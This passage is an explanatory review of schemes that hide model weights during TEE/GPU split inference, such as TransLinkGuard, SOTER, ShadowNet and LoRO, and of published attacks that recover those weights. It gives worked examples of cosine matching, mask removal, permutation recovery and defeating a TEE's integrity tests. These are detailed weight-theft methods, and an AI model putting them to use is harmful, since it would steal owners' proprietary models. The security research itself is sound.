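If the attack works because each hidden unit has its own equations, the obvious fix is to mix the inputs before expanding. Each hidden unit's z is a weighted sum of the block's inputs, so the owner could substitute that sum into the unit's polynomial, multiply it out, add the resulting polynomials across all units, and publish only the total. In an ungated block, this would also remove V from the release.

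For example, suppose one unit computes x₁² and another computes (x₁ + x₂)², and an output adds them. The owner publishes

y₁ = 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂²

and the attacker sees the coefficients 2, 2 and 1 instead of two separate units. The middle term, which multiplies two different inputs, is called a cross term. In exact arithmetic the multiplied-out polynomial gives the same outputs as the elementwise one, so the repair costs no accuracy.

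Neither team considers this repair, which would need far more coefficients than the elementwise version. A polynomial of degree d in n inputs has (n + d)! / (n! d!) coefficients, so with 4,096 inputs, each output needs 8,394,753 coefficients at degree 2 and about 2 × 10²⁴ at degree 8. The elementwise version needs nine per hidden unit at degree 8, or 129,024 per output if the owner protects all 14,336 units.

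Even a degree-2 polynomial would need about 34 billion coefficients for one layer with 4,096 outputs, nearly three times as many as the order-8 TaylorMLP release needs for all 32 layers. The TaylorMLP release was small enough to be practical only because its expansion was elementwise. Llama's gated blocks would need even more coefficients, because multiplying by xU raises the degree by one. An order-2 expansion then becomes a degree-3 polynomial with about 11.5 billion coefficients per output.

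An owner might compromise by mixing a few hidden units at a time. This is possible because the released model evaluates a polynomial instead of SiLU, and a polynomial with cross terms can undo the mixing, whereas SiLU cannot. The owner would publish mixed columns of V and, for each small group, one polynomial in the mixed values. The table shows the overhead at order 8 for the same 1.31 billion weights, excluding the extra terms that Llama's gates would require.

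| Units mixed together | Coefficients per group and output | Numbers per hidden weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TaylorMLP) | 9 | 9 | 11.8 billion |
| 2 | 45 | 22.5 | 29.5 billion |
| 4 | 495 | about 124 | 162 billion |
| 8 | 12,870 | about 1,609 | 2.1 trillion |

Mixing in pairs takes 2.5 times as much storage as TaylorMLP, which some owners could accept.

### Separating the hidden units again

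From y₁ alone, an attacker can't tell which units produced it. The coefficients 2, 2 and 1 also fit 2(x₁ + ½x₂)² + ½x₂², which would mean quite different incoming weights. But a layer has many outputs, and they all use the same hidden units. Suppose a second output gives the units weights of 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 1:

y₂ = x₁² + 3(x₁ + x₂)² = 4x₁² + 6x₁x₂ + 3x₂²

The attacker writes each output's coefficients as a symmetric matrix, with half of the cross term's coefficient in each off-diagonal entry. The rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1) for y₁, and (4, 3) and (3, 3) for y₂. Multiplying the second matrix by the inverse of the first gives the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3).

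The eigenvectors of a matrix are the vectors it only stretches or shrinks. This matrix leaves (1, 0) unchanged and stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 3. Those two vectors are the incoming weights of the hidden units, and the factors 1 and 3 are the ratios between each unit's outgoing weights to the two outputs. If two units have the same ratio, the attacker can pick another pair of outputs.

This calculation undoes pairwise mixing. The attacker finds the directions of the two original units, rewrites the coefficients unit by unit, and divides one order by another as before. Groups of four or eight need 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 matrices, which any laptop can handle. At group sizes practical for an owner, mixing would therefore add little work to the attack on an ungated block.

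Mixing all the inputs at once is harder to undo, because a Llama-3-8B layer has 14,336 hidden units and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has at most 4,096 independent eigenvectors. The attacker then needs tensors, which are tables of numbers with three or more indices. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, review what these reveal about a network with one hidden layer. If f is one of its outputs, its third derivative is

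∇³f(x) = γ₁ a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + γ₂ a₂⊗a₂⊗a₂ + …

with one term per hidden unit. Here aⱼ lists the incoming weights of unit j, γⱼ is a number that depends on x, and a⊗a⊗a is the three-way table of all products of three entries of a. Each term has rank one, like the table of Taylor coefficients.

Splitting such a sum back into its terms is called tensor decomposition. A matrix can usually be split into rank-one terms in many ways, as with y₁. Under fairly mild conditions, a tensor with three or more indices can be split in only one way, apart from the order of the terms and the scale of the vectors in them. Kruskal found the earliest such conditions. The decomposition can be unique even when it has more terms than the tensor has rows, which matters for an MLP block that widens in the middle.

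*Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015) uses tensor decomposition to train networks with one hidden layer. Its method, NN-LIFT, uses input-output examples to estimate the average third derivative of the output with respect to the input, by multiplying each output by a function of the input's probability distribution. It decomposes the resulting tensor to get the incoming weights, finds the biases with a Fourier method, and fits the outgoing weights by linear regression.

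Their guarantee requires a known input distribution, sigmoid-like activations whose third derivatives don't average to zero, and hidden units that aren't redundant. An attacker with a standalone release could meet the first requirement by choosing the inputs. But for normally distributed inputs, their bound on the number of examples grows with the number of hidden units times the cube of the input dimension. For a Llama-3-8B layer, this product is about 10¹⁵, before accounting for the desired accuracy or badly conditioned weights.

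An attacker wouldn't need any examples to attack a multiplied-out Taylor release. Taylor coefficients are derivatives divided by factorials, so the owner would be publishing the quantities that NN-LIFT has to estimate. In the highest-degree part of the release, each hidden unit contributes one rank-one term, and the attacker would know every coefficient up to rounding.

Whether those coefficients determine the weights depends on the degree and the size of the layer. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, give a condition of Kruskal's type for networks whose activation raises each number to the power r. With d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden units and d₂ outputs, the weights are unique up to order and scale, for almost all choices of weights, if

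r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1)

They also point out that standard tensor algorithms can then recover the weights in polynomial time. They don't apply the condition to Llama, but with its 4,096 inputs, 14,336 hidden units and 4,096 outputs, the right side is just over 6, so degree 7 is enough. With only the 10,000 protected units, the right side is about 3.9, so degree 4 is enough. TaylorMLP also first matched Llama-3-8B's original average accuracy at order 4.

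These figures are for an ungated block with generic weights, and trained weights may be less favourable. The exact condition uses the Kruskal ranks of the two weight matrices in place of d₂ and d₀. A Kruskal rank of k means that any k weight vectors are linearly independent. If both ranks were 2,000 instead of 4,096, the layer with 14,336 units would need degree 14. Two units with parallel incoming weights would break uniqueness, though an attacker could treat them as one unit.

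Decomposition can also fail in practice. Borsoi and colleagues note that it is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every tensor, and that the stronger guarantees for slightly inaccurate tensors require nearly orthogonal vectors. Size is also a problem for the attacker, since the degree-4 part alone has about 12 trillion coefficients per output. None of these results shows that someone could break a fully mixed release of a Llama-sized layer, though such a release would also be too large for an owner to publish.

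### Added numbers that do hide the secret

Extra numbers do protect the original in additive secret sharing, which multiparty protocols use to split a weight of 7 into shares such as 52 and −45. Suppose instead that weights are whole numbers from 0 to 99 and arithmetic wraps around after 99. If the owner draws 52 at random to hide the 7, the second share is 55, because 52 + 55 = 107, which wraps around to 7.

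Someone who sees only the 55 learns nothing about the weight. If the weight were 8, the other share would have been 53, and if it were 30, the other share would have been 75. For each of the 100 possible weights, exactly one value of the random share produces the 55, and all those values were equally likely. This is true however much computing power the attacker has. Each weight needs a fresh random number, though, because reusing one would reveal the differences between weights.

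With three shares, the owner draws two random numbers and calculates the third so that all three add up to the weight. An attacker who has only two of them learns nothing about the weight. The owner can add more shares without weakening the protection as long as the attacker is missing at least one, but if the owner publishes every share, anyone can add them up. Each Taylor coefficient, by contrast, depends on the weight itself, so the attacker can start solving for the weight once they have two useful orders.

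In a standalone release, the owner can't withhold a share because the user's machine needs every number to run the model. A TEE can hold one back, and the dense mask works in much the same way. Masks with less randomness need less work from the TEE. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-4 mask uses 32,768 random numbers to cover nearly 16.8 million weights, and column scaling uses 4,096. Each time the TEE changes keys, the GPU receives another 16.8 million numbers that depend on the same weights, masked with only 32,768 or 4,096 new random numbers.

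## Permuting and rescaling neurons, and matching them by direction

Permuting and scaling the columns of W doesn't change their directions, so an attacker who has a similar model to compare with can still recognise them.

### One layer of TransLinkGuard

TransLinkGuard shuffles the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer and reorders the weights to match. Suppose the list is (5, 7, 9) and a column of the query matrix is (1, 0, 2), so the correct result is 5·1 + 7·0 + 9·2 = 23. If the secret order puts the last number first, the GPU gets the list (9, 5, 7) and the column (2, 1, 0), and the result is still 23. A thief who copies the weights but uses the unshuffled list gets 17.

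Each layer has its own secret order. *TransLinkGuard* describes the steps for a classic transformer layer, which normalises the list after each block. V and W are again the first and second matrices of the MLP block.

| Where | What happens | Order of the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | attention, with the rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the output matrix shuffled | this layer's secret order |
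| GPU | multiplication by V, with its rows shuffled | original order |
| TEE | applies the activation, adds a random mask and shuffles the hidden values | next layer's secret order |
| GPU | multiplication by W, with its rows shuffled to match | original order, still masked |
| TEE | removes the mask's effect, adds the block's input, normalises and shuffles | next layer's secret order |

The TEE can prepare the mask's effect in advance, as in *Slalom*. (The paper's formulas treat the hidden list as if it were as long as the list between layers. In most real models it is longer, so it would need a secret order of its own.)

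The device's owner can read every matrix on the GPU, and every entry still has its original value. The first layer starts from the original order, so its attention matrices and V aren't shuffled. For Llama-2-7B and a 128-token input, the TEE performs about 0.01 percent of the model's arithmetic. The paper counts operations and doesn't report running times.

Its security argument is that an attacker has a 1 in d! chance of guessing the order of d rows, and with d = 4,096, d! has more than 13,000 digits. But this only rules out guessing the whole order at once. An attacker who can recognise rows one at a time needs at most 4,096 × 4,096 comparisons, about 16.8 million, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

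The paper's tests didn't include an attacker who compares the shuffled rows with those of a public model. In the main test, the attacker copied the shuffled weights and trained the copy on about 1 percent of the task data. These surrogates were on average 1.01 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 2.50 times when the model was unprotected. In another test, the attacker trained W and the normalisation from scratch and copied everything else. Against RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, the surrogate scored 78.12 percent on a sentiment task, while the black-box baseline scored 75.80.

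### SOTER and TSQP

SOTER multiplies each matrix by a single secret number. The columns keep their order and relative lengths, so each matrix on the GPU has only one unknown. When SOTER changes the number, the new copy is another multiple of the same matrix.

TSQP protects quantized models. A quantized layer stores its weights as small integers and a scale, so 0.04 might be stored as 8 with a scale of 0.005. TSQP gives the GPU the integers and keeps the scale in the TEE, which multiplies the GPU's result by the scale. Because the integers alone would closely resemble those of the public base model, the owner first trains the model with an extra penalty for similarity to the base model. The penalty can't be very strong, since the model still has to perform its task.

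### How far fine-tuning turns a column

The cosine of the angle between two columns measures how similar their directions are. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for columns that point the same way and 0 for columns at right angles. Multiplying a column by a positive factor doesn't change the cosine.

In high-dimensional space, unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a typical size of 1/√n, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of BERT-Base and 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Among the cosines between a 768-dimensional column and 767 random ones, the largest is usually about 0.11.

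In *Game of Arrows*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind TaylorMLP) fine-tuned three public models and calculated the cosine between each fine-tuned column and several columns of the public base model.

| Column of the base model | Average cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| the one it came from | 0.9994 | about 2° |
| the most similar other column | 0.20 | about 78° |
| a random other column | 0.005 | almost 90° |

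Trained columns resemble one another more than random directions do, but the right match is still easy to identify. A column could turn by 60 degrees during fine-tuning and keep a cosine of 0.5 with its original, well above the 0.20 of the closest wrong match.

Wang and colleagues explain the small angle partly by citing research that fine-tuning makes a roughly low-rank change to a matrix. This is weak support, because a low-rank change can be large. The measured angles are better evidence, though they come from short fine-tuning runs of at most ten passes through the data.

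### An example with three columns

Suppose the public base model has a matrix with the columns (2, 1, 2), (−2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, −2), which are perpendicular and each have length 3. After fine-tuning, the owner's private columns are (2.1, 1, 1.9), (−2, 2.1, 0.9) and (1, 1.9, −2.1). The owner multiplies them by 5, 0.5 and 2, shuffles them, and gives them to the GPU. This table lists the columns the GPU receives on the left, followed by their cosines with the public columns.

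| Obfuscated column | Base column 1 | Base column 2 | Base column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3.8, −4.2) | −0.03 | −0.03 | **0.999** |
| (10.5, 5, 9.5) | **0.999** | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| (−1, 1.05, 0.45) | −0.01 | **0.999** | 0.04 |

The attacker reads the order from the table. To estimate the scales, they assume that fine-tuning barely changed the columns' lengths. The first obfuscated column has length 6.007 and its match has length 3, so they multiply the obfuscated column by 3/6.007 and get (0.999, 1.898, −2.098). The true private column is (1, 1.9, −2.1). The lengths of the three estimates are wrong by 0.1, 0.1 and 1.2 percent.

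The attacker uses the public columns only to identify the private ones. The recovered directions come from the private columns, so they include whatever the owner's training added. If the owner had used a negative scaling factor, the cosine for the correct match would be close to −1, and the attacker would look for the largest absolute cosine.

TransLinkGuard keeps rows rather than columns intact in most matrices, so the attacker matches rows there. The query, key and value matrices and V all share one secret order, so the attacker can join the corresponding rows of all four into one long row. In a model the size of BERT-Base, this row has 5,376 entries, which makes accidental matches even rarer.

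### ArrowMatch

ArrowMatch, the attack that Wang and colleagues built on this idea, compares each obfuscated column with every column of the same matrix in the public base model and picks the one closest in direction. It then scales each obfuscated column to the length of its match and moves it to the match's position. This gives the attacker a complete initial model, which they train briefly on less than 1 percent of the original training data to correct the remaining errors in the lengths.

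The team attacked the 86-million-parameter image model ViT-Base, the language models BERT-Base and GPT2-Base, and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL. The tasks were three kinds of image classification and four language problems, such as judging the sentiment of a film review (SST-2) or whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They tested five schemes, including SOTER, TSQP and TransLinkGuard.

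The attack put every column in the right position for BERT-Base and GPT2-Base, and at least 99.98 percent of them for ViT-Base. After training, the columns' lengths were off by 0.01 to 1.8 percent on average. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy on some of the tasks, in percent. In the white-box column, the attacker has the unprotected weights.

| Model and task | Black-box | SOTER | TSQP | TransLinkGuard | White-box |
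|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 44.08 | 87.77 | 86.77 | 89.89 | 92.76 |
| ViT-Base, Food101 | 36.25 | 83.38 | 81.83 | 85.56 | 91.49 |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 56.48 | 83.16 | 82.73 | 83.58 | 83.91 |
| GPT2-Base, MNLI | 42.64 | 79.93 | 73.29 | 81.15 | 81.15 |
| GPT2-Base, SST-2 | 48.85 | 89.45 | 90.02 | 90.14 | 91.28 |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 66.97 | 94.72 | 95.18 | 94.95 | 94.95 |

Across the twelve combinations of model and task, the surrogates averaged 1.0 percentage point below the white-box result for TransLinkGuard, 1.9 for SOTER and 2.7 for TSQP. The black-box baseline was about 35 points below the white-box result. Keeping 20 percent of the weights inside the TEE, as SOTER does, and training for dissimilarity, as TSQP does, gave a little protection, mainly on the image tasks.

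When the team trained surrogates from the obfuscated weights without matching them first, accuracy was close to guessing. TransLinkGuard's main test had used this kind of attacker, which explains why the scheme looked so strong. The matching attack also needs little compute. According to Wang and colleagues' instructions for reproducing it, it takes about seven hours for all four models on two workstation GPUs.

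Wang and colleagues report that the attack is 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, and the white-box result 1.70 times. These ratios are less informative than they look, because the baseline was weak. Its GPT2-Base model scored 48.85 percent on SST-2, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Its ViT-Base model scored 44.08 percent on CIFAR-100, whereas Zhou and colleagues got 68.44 percent by fine-tuning the whole public model on 1 percent of the data. A stronger baseline would lower the ratios, but the surrogates would still be nearly as good as the stolen model.

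The reported accuracy probably understates the danger to TransLinkGuard. Permutation doesn't change the length of any column, so an attacker who knows the scheme can put the columns back without rescaling them. If every match is right, this recovers the matrices exactly, without any training. With SOTER, an attacker could estimate the single scaling factor from the lengths of all 768 columns together, which should be more accurate than estimating a separate factor for each column.

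The attack worked equally well when the owner fine-tuned with LoRA. Its largest target had only 1.5 billion parameters, but the wider matrices of larger models should make matching easier. Zhou and colleagues used the same matching step in their own attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer language model, protected with TransLinkGuard. They reached 89.65 percent on MNLI, compared with a white-box result of 91.41 percent.

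### ArrowCloak adds a shared direction

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to stop the matching. It uses a secret vector v, a random combination of the private columns, to turn every column away from its original direction.

In the three-column example, the coefficients might be −1, 2 and 1, which gives v = (−5.1, 5.1, −2.2). If the owner doubles the first private column and adds v once, the GPU receives (−0.9, 7.1, 1.6). Its cosines with the three base columns are 0.39, 0.80 and 0.46, so ArrowMatch would assign it to the second column instead of the first.

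The TEE can undo this with little computation. For the input (1, 0, 1), the GPU returns 0.7 for this column. The TEE multiplies the input by v to get −7.3, subtracts that from 0.7 to get 8, and halves the 8 to get 4, which is what the private column would have given.

The team measured the following times per input, in milliseconds, on a desktop computer with an Intel SGX processor and an older gaming GPU. Slalom, as used here, sends the weights to the GPU without hiding them.

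| Method | ViT-Base | GPT2-Base | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 778 | 1,779 | 23,290 |
| ArrowCloak | 324 | 725 | 6,394 |
| TSQP | 230 | 493 | 4,382 |
| Slalom | 227 | 485 | 4,341 |

Running a model with ArrowCloak was 2.4 to 3.6 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE, and took 42 to 50 percent longer than running it with unprotected weights. Recovering the correct outputs in the TEE took about 41 percent of ArrowCloak's running time. TSQP's secret scale added almost no time, which is why designers liked scaling.

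Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch produced surrogates that averaged 60.0 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for the black-box baseline. This is 1.10 times the baseline, while surrogates averaged 1.65 times the baseline under the best earlier scheme for each task. The paper claims 6.5 times better protection, which is the ratio of the excesses over the baseline, 0.65 and 0.10.

The average combines results well above and well below the baseline. BERT-Base reached 73.51 percent on SST-2, 18 points above the baseline, but fell 7 points below it on QNLI, another language task. With such weak baselines, we can't tell from these figures whether ArrowCloak leaks a little or nothing.

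The directions leak a little information. The average cosine between an obfuscated column and its original in the base model was about 0.10, nearly three times the typical size for unrelated directions. That cosine alone isn't enough to identify a column, because some wrong column will usually have a higher one by chance.

All these tests used ArrowMatch, which has no step for removing v. They show that ArrowCloak stops direct matching, but an attacker who knows the design would try to remove v first, as Zhou and colleagues later did by comparing several views.

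### Without a public base model

ArrowMatch depends on a public base model that the attacker can identify and download. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because training a language model from scratch costs too much for most owners. Fingerprinting can help identify the base model, and so can the matching itself, since the right model should give thousands of cosines close to 1 and an unrelated one almost none.

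An owner could try to prevent matching by training the model further from its base. TSQP does this deliberately, but its surrogates still came within about 3 points of the white-box result on average. To make matching fail, the owner would have to turn most columns by more than about 75 degrees, which is nearly the same as training a new model.

If the owner trains from scratch, the attacker has nothing to match the columns against. Wang and colleagues say the older lightweight schemes may then be viable, but they didn't test this. How much each scheme protects the weights depends on what it leaves unknown to the attacker.

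SOTER would gain very little. A model the size of BERT-Base has 72 weight matrices in its transformer layers, so the attacker would have to find at most 72 numbers for the part on the GPU. They could fit these numbers by comparing the copy's outputs with the real model's. The 20 percent of layers inside the TEE would protect the model better, since the attacker would have to train replacements for them without a public version to start from.

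If every column had its own secret factor, the same model would have about 83,000 unknown factors. Finding them would be much harder than finding 72 numbers, but these matrices contain 85 million weights, so the attacker would still have to learn only about a thousandth as many numbers as someone training from scratch. How much data this would take is an open question.

There are too many possible orders to try, and training can't easily discover the right one, so permutation seems to offer more protection. But in TransLinkGuard, the values passing through the GPU give the attacker another way to find the order. The GPU receives the MLP block's input in one layer's secret order and the next layer's input in another. The TEE adds the block's input to its output, so most numbers in the second list should rise and fall with their counterparts in the first.

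An attacker could record both lists for a few thousand tokens and pair up the positions whose values vary together. The first layer's order is public, so they could start there and work out the other orders one layer at a time. In the paper's formulas, the rows of W follow the same order as the next layer's list, so this would undo the whole permutation without a base model. Neither team tried this attack, and it would work less well in layers where the MLP's output is much larger than its input. The TEE's random mask wouldn't prevent the attack, because the mask hides the values inside the block and the attacker uses only the values that go in and come out.

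## Adding sparse, low-rank or reused noise

Noise can change a column's direction, which shuffling and rescaling cannot do. A dense mask of fresh random numbers saves the TEE no work, so designers mask only a few entries, build the mask from a few columns, or reuse noise.

### Sparse masks

NNSplitter would mask only about 1,700 of the 85 million weights in a model the size of BERT-Base, but this is enough to ruin the model. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the image model ViT-Base, an attacker who used the released weights without repairing them got 1.94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.44 percent for the original model. But the GPU still holds the other 99.998 percent of the weights, unchanged and in their original positions.

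The attacker only has to find the masked entries and replace them with reasonable values, not recover the original weights. Zhou and colleagues compare each released column with its counterpart in the public base model. Fine-tuning changes most entries slightly, so an entry that differs a lot is probably masked. Because fine-tuning changes some rows and columns more than others, they divide each difference by the typical difference in its row and column. They flag the largest results, replace those entries with the public model's values, and train the model briefly. The resulting surrogate model reached 90.28 percent.

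Larger mask values wouldn't help the owner much. Suppose a column has 768 entries with a typical size of 0.04. Adding 1 to one entry lowers the column's cosine similarity to the original to about 0.74, which is far above the 0.20 for the closest wrong match in the earlier tests. Adding 10 lowers it to about 0.11, which could defeat the matching, but a 10 among values around 0.04 is easy to spot and delete.

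The owner could instead mask more entries, as Magnitude does with the largest 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues copied the other 99 percent into a public model and trained it. The resulting surrogates averaged 3.91 times the accuracy of the black-box baseline, compared with 4.28 times for unprotected models. They also found that bringing surrogates down to the baseline for the image networks ResNet34 and VGG19 required the TEE to do about 70 percent of the model's arithmetic on average, ranging from 5 to 100 percent depending on the network and the task.

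### Low-rank masks

A low-rank mask changes every entry, but it moves each column only along a few directions. In the earlier example, the columns (3, 0) and (1, 4) became (8, 10) and (0, 2) because the mask added multiples of (1, 2). The direction (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), so the mask has no effect along it. The dot product of (2, −1) with the first column is 6 both before masking (2·3 − 1·0) and after (2·8 − 1·10). With the second column, it is −2 both before and after.

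A rank-4 mask on columns of 4,096 entries leaves 4,092 dimensions readable in this way. The mask protects the weights only because the attacker doesn't know which four directions to avoid.

LoRO, a scheme from NeurIPS 2025, adds a mask of this kind to each weight matrix and changes the mask regularly. Owners have a reason to keep the rank low, since correcting for a rank-4 mask took about three times as long as for a rank-1 mask in the prototype that Zhou and colleagues timed.

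Changing the mask lets the attacker find its directions. Suppose a private matrix has the columns (3, 0, 1) and (1, 4, 2), and the attacker records three views of it, each with a fresh rank-one mask.

| View | Secret mask direction | Released columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (5, 2, 1) and (0, 3, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 2) and (1, 7, 5) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 2) and (2, 4, 3) |

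The attacker subtracts view 2 from view 1 and gets (2, 1, −1) and (−1, −4, −3). The private weights cancel, so these columns contain only mask, and they span the plane through the first two mask directions. Subtracting view 3 from view 1 gives (1, 2, −1) and (−2, −1, −1), which span the plane through the first and third directions. The planes meet along (1, 1, 0), the mask direction of view 1. Comparing view 2 with the other views gives its mask direction, (0, 1, 1), in the same way.

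The attacker can now split the first difference into its parts:

(2, 1, −1) = 2·(1, 1, 0) − 1·(0, 1, 1)

The mask in view 1 therefore added 2·(1, 1, 0) to the first column. Subtracting this from (5, 2, 1) recovers the private column, (3, 0, 1), exactly. The attacker needed no base model or training data.

The calculation works against LoRO if each key change uses new mask directions. If the owner kept the directions and changed only the amounts added along them, the attacker would still learn the directions but not the weights' components along them. These missing components cover only a few of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the attacker could get rough values for them from a public base model.

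If the base model is public, one view may be enough. The attacker subtracts the public matrix from the released one, which leaves the mask plus the changes from fine-tuning. A singular value decomposition finds the directions along which a matrix is largest, so it will pick out the mask's few directions if the mask is much larger than those changes. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this shortcut.

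### The same mask on several filters

ShadowNet uses dense masks, but too few of them. Zhang and colleagues describe how it protects a layer of an image model, where each filter corresponds to a column. For a layer with 64 filters, the owner draws 13 random masks and adds a randomly chosen one to each filter. The owner then shuffles the 64 masked filters together with the 13 masks and gives all 77 to the GPU.

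The GPU applies the masked filters and the masks to the input, and the TEE subtracts each mask's result from the results of the filters that use it. The TEE doesn't have to multiply by the masks itself, but every mask is on the GPU, where the attacker can read it.

Suppose a filter's weights are (0.02, −0.01, 0.03) and its mask is (1.4, −0.8, 0.5). The GPU receives (1.42, −0.81, 0.53) and, elsewhere in the shuffled list, (1.4, −0.8, 0.5). Subtracting the second from the first gives the filter's weights.

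The attacker doesn't know which two items to subtract, so they try every pair, or 2,926 pairs for 77 items. Most differences still contain noise and have large, widely scattered entries. When both items contain the same mask, the noise cancels and the entries are small. Zhang and colleagues treated a variance below 0.01 as a sign of this cancellation. Some of the low-variance differences are one filter minus another, and they discarded these as redundant.

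They then put each recovered filter where the nearest filter sits in the public model, which was the correct position for more than 95 percent of them, and trained the resulting model on a little data. In ten of the twelve combinations of network and task, this surrogate came within 4.4 percentage points of the unprotected model. Both exceptions were on AlexNet, an older image network, where the surrogates scored 35.98 and 73.93 percent, compared with 76.55 and 90.01 percent for the unprotected models. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 4.28 times the black-box baseline for both ShadowNet and unprotected models, but their individual ShadowNet results average about 4.0 times.

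According to Zhou and colleagues, ShadowNet also rescales each filter, a step Zhang and colleagues don't mention. Rescaling would prevent simple subtraction from cancelling the masks. But the masks are much larger than the weights, so a masked filter and its mask would still point in almost the same direction, and the attacker could find the multiple of one that best cancels the other.

### A secret stock of ten masks

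An attacker can also remove noise that the TEE never reveals separately, if the TEE builds it from the same few vectors each time. In the precomputed-noise design described earlier, the TEE stores ten secret vectors and makes each new mask by summing them with fresh random coefficients.

These masks hide activations, but in a scheme like TransLinkGuard they also indirectly protect the weights. The TEE takes a list a of activations, adds a mask m, shuffles the sum into a secret order ρ, and gives the GPU (a + m)ρ. Without the mask, an attacker could submit a list with a single 1 and see where the shuffle put it. A fresh random mask each time would hide the 1.

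In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (February 2026), Saini, Jiang and Liu remove the noise in two steps. The attacker first submits a list of zeros about a dozen times. Each reply is mρ, the shuffled mask by itself, and is a combination of the same ten shuffled vectors. From these replies the attacker computes a matrix Q whose ten columns have length 1, are perpendicular to one another and span every possible shuffled mask. The filter

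C = I − QQᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, turns any combination of those vectors into zero.

The attacker then submits a list with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, and multiplies the reply by C to remove the mask. If the secret order moved the 1 to position k, the result is the k-th column of C, which the attacker can look up.

Here is a case with lists of three numbers and one secret vector, (2, 1, 2). The secret order puts the last number first, so every shuffled mask is a multiple of (2, 2, 1). A list of zeros might return (10, 10, 5), which gives away this direction. The filter is then

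| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5/9 | −4/9 | −2/9 |
| Row 2 | −4/9 | 5/9 | −2/9 |
| Row 3 | −2/9 | −2/9 | 8/9 |

The attacker submits (1, 0, 0). The TEE adds three times the secret vector, shuffles, and returns (6, 7, 3). Multiplying by C gives (−4/9, 5/9, −2/9), which is column 2 of C, so the shuffle moves the first number to the second position. Two more queries give the rest of the order.

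The same steps work on a real model, where the lists are longer. Once the attacker knows ρ, they can put the rows of W back in order and then use the same method to find the order of the next layer's input. The table gives the time to recover one layer's secret order when the TEE uses ten stored vectors.

| Model | Length of hidden list | Queries | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
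| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

These times come from a single-threaded program. At 6.2 minutes each, the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B would take a little over three hours, plus some time for the shorter lists between layers. The reconstructed model scored 82.34 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 when the TEE was involved. The attack recovers the weights exactly and does not need a public base model, so training a model from scratch would not protect it.

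Saini, Jiang and Liu tested two countermeasures. In the first, the TEE combined a random selection of the stored vectors instead of all of them. All the masks still came from the same ten-dimensional space, so the attacker only needed more samples. In the second, the TEE stored more vectors, and the attack time grew in proportion. An attacker who doesn't know how many vectors the TEE stores can keep sending lists of zeros until the replies stop adding new directions.

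The filter fails only if the stored vectors span nearly all 14,336 dimensions, but the table of vectors and corrections would then be larger than W. On a TEE with 128 MB of memory, the limit for Llama-3-8B is about 56 vectors.

The attack's algebra is convincing, but the team ran it on its own simulation of a system like TransLinkGuard with a fixed stock of masks. The team argues that such schemes would need a fixed stock to run large models, but that doesn't mean TransLinkGuard uses one. The attacker also has to send the TEE lists of its own choosing in place of the GPU's real results, whereas Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who only records the data being exchanged.

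A TEE that checked the GPU's work might notice the false results. SOTER and TSQP check it by mixing the real inputs with test inputs whose answers the TEE already knows. But they build these tests from a fixed stock too, which has ten inputs in SOTER. The attacker records two separate batches of traffic and finds the directions that both span. The real inputs differ between batches, so the shared directions belong to the tests. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else.

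In the simulation, this worked every time once the attacker had enough samples. However, the simulated inputs were random numbers from a normal distribution. Real activations tend to share some directions, which could make the tests harder to isolate.

### Collapse: lining up the views

Collapse, the attack that Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, targets all four cheap operations at once. The attacker records several views of the form

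(W + S + Lₜ)DₜΠₜ

where t numbers the views. The low-rank mask L, the scaling D and the permutation Π change with every view, while the sparse mask S stays the same.

Collapse depends on the key changes that owners make for protection, because comparing copies of the same weights under different keys separates the weights from the masks. It needs only four copies, which a scheme that changes keys every few rounds will produce during ordinary use.

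The columns are in a different order in each view, so the attacker has to line them up first. They take 32 columns from each of two views, put them side by side, and compute the rank of the result, which is the number of independent directions among the columns. Suppose both masks have rank 2. If the two sets come from entirely different private columns, all 64 released columns are independent and the rank is 64. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, everything in them is a combination of those 32 columns and four mask directions, so the rank is only 36. In general,

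rank = k + s + 2r, up to a maximum of 2k

where k is the number of columns from each view, r is the rank of each mask, and s is the number of private columns in the second set that are missing from the first. Scaling doesn't affect the test, because a longer or shorter column still points in the same direction. The sparse mask doesn't either, since it is the same in every view and the test can treat W + S as one matrix.

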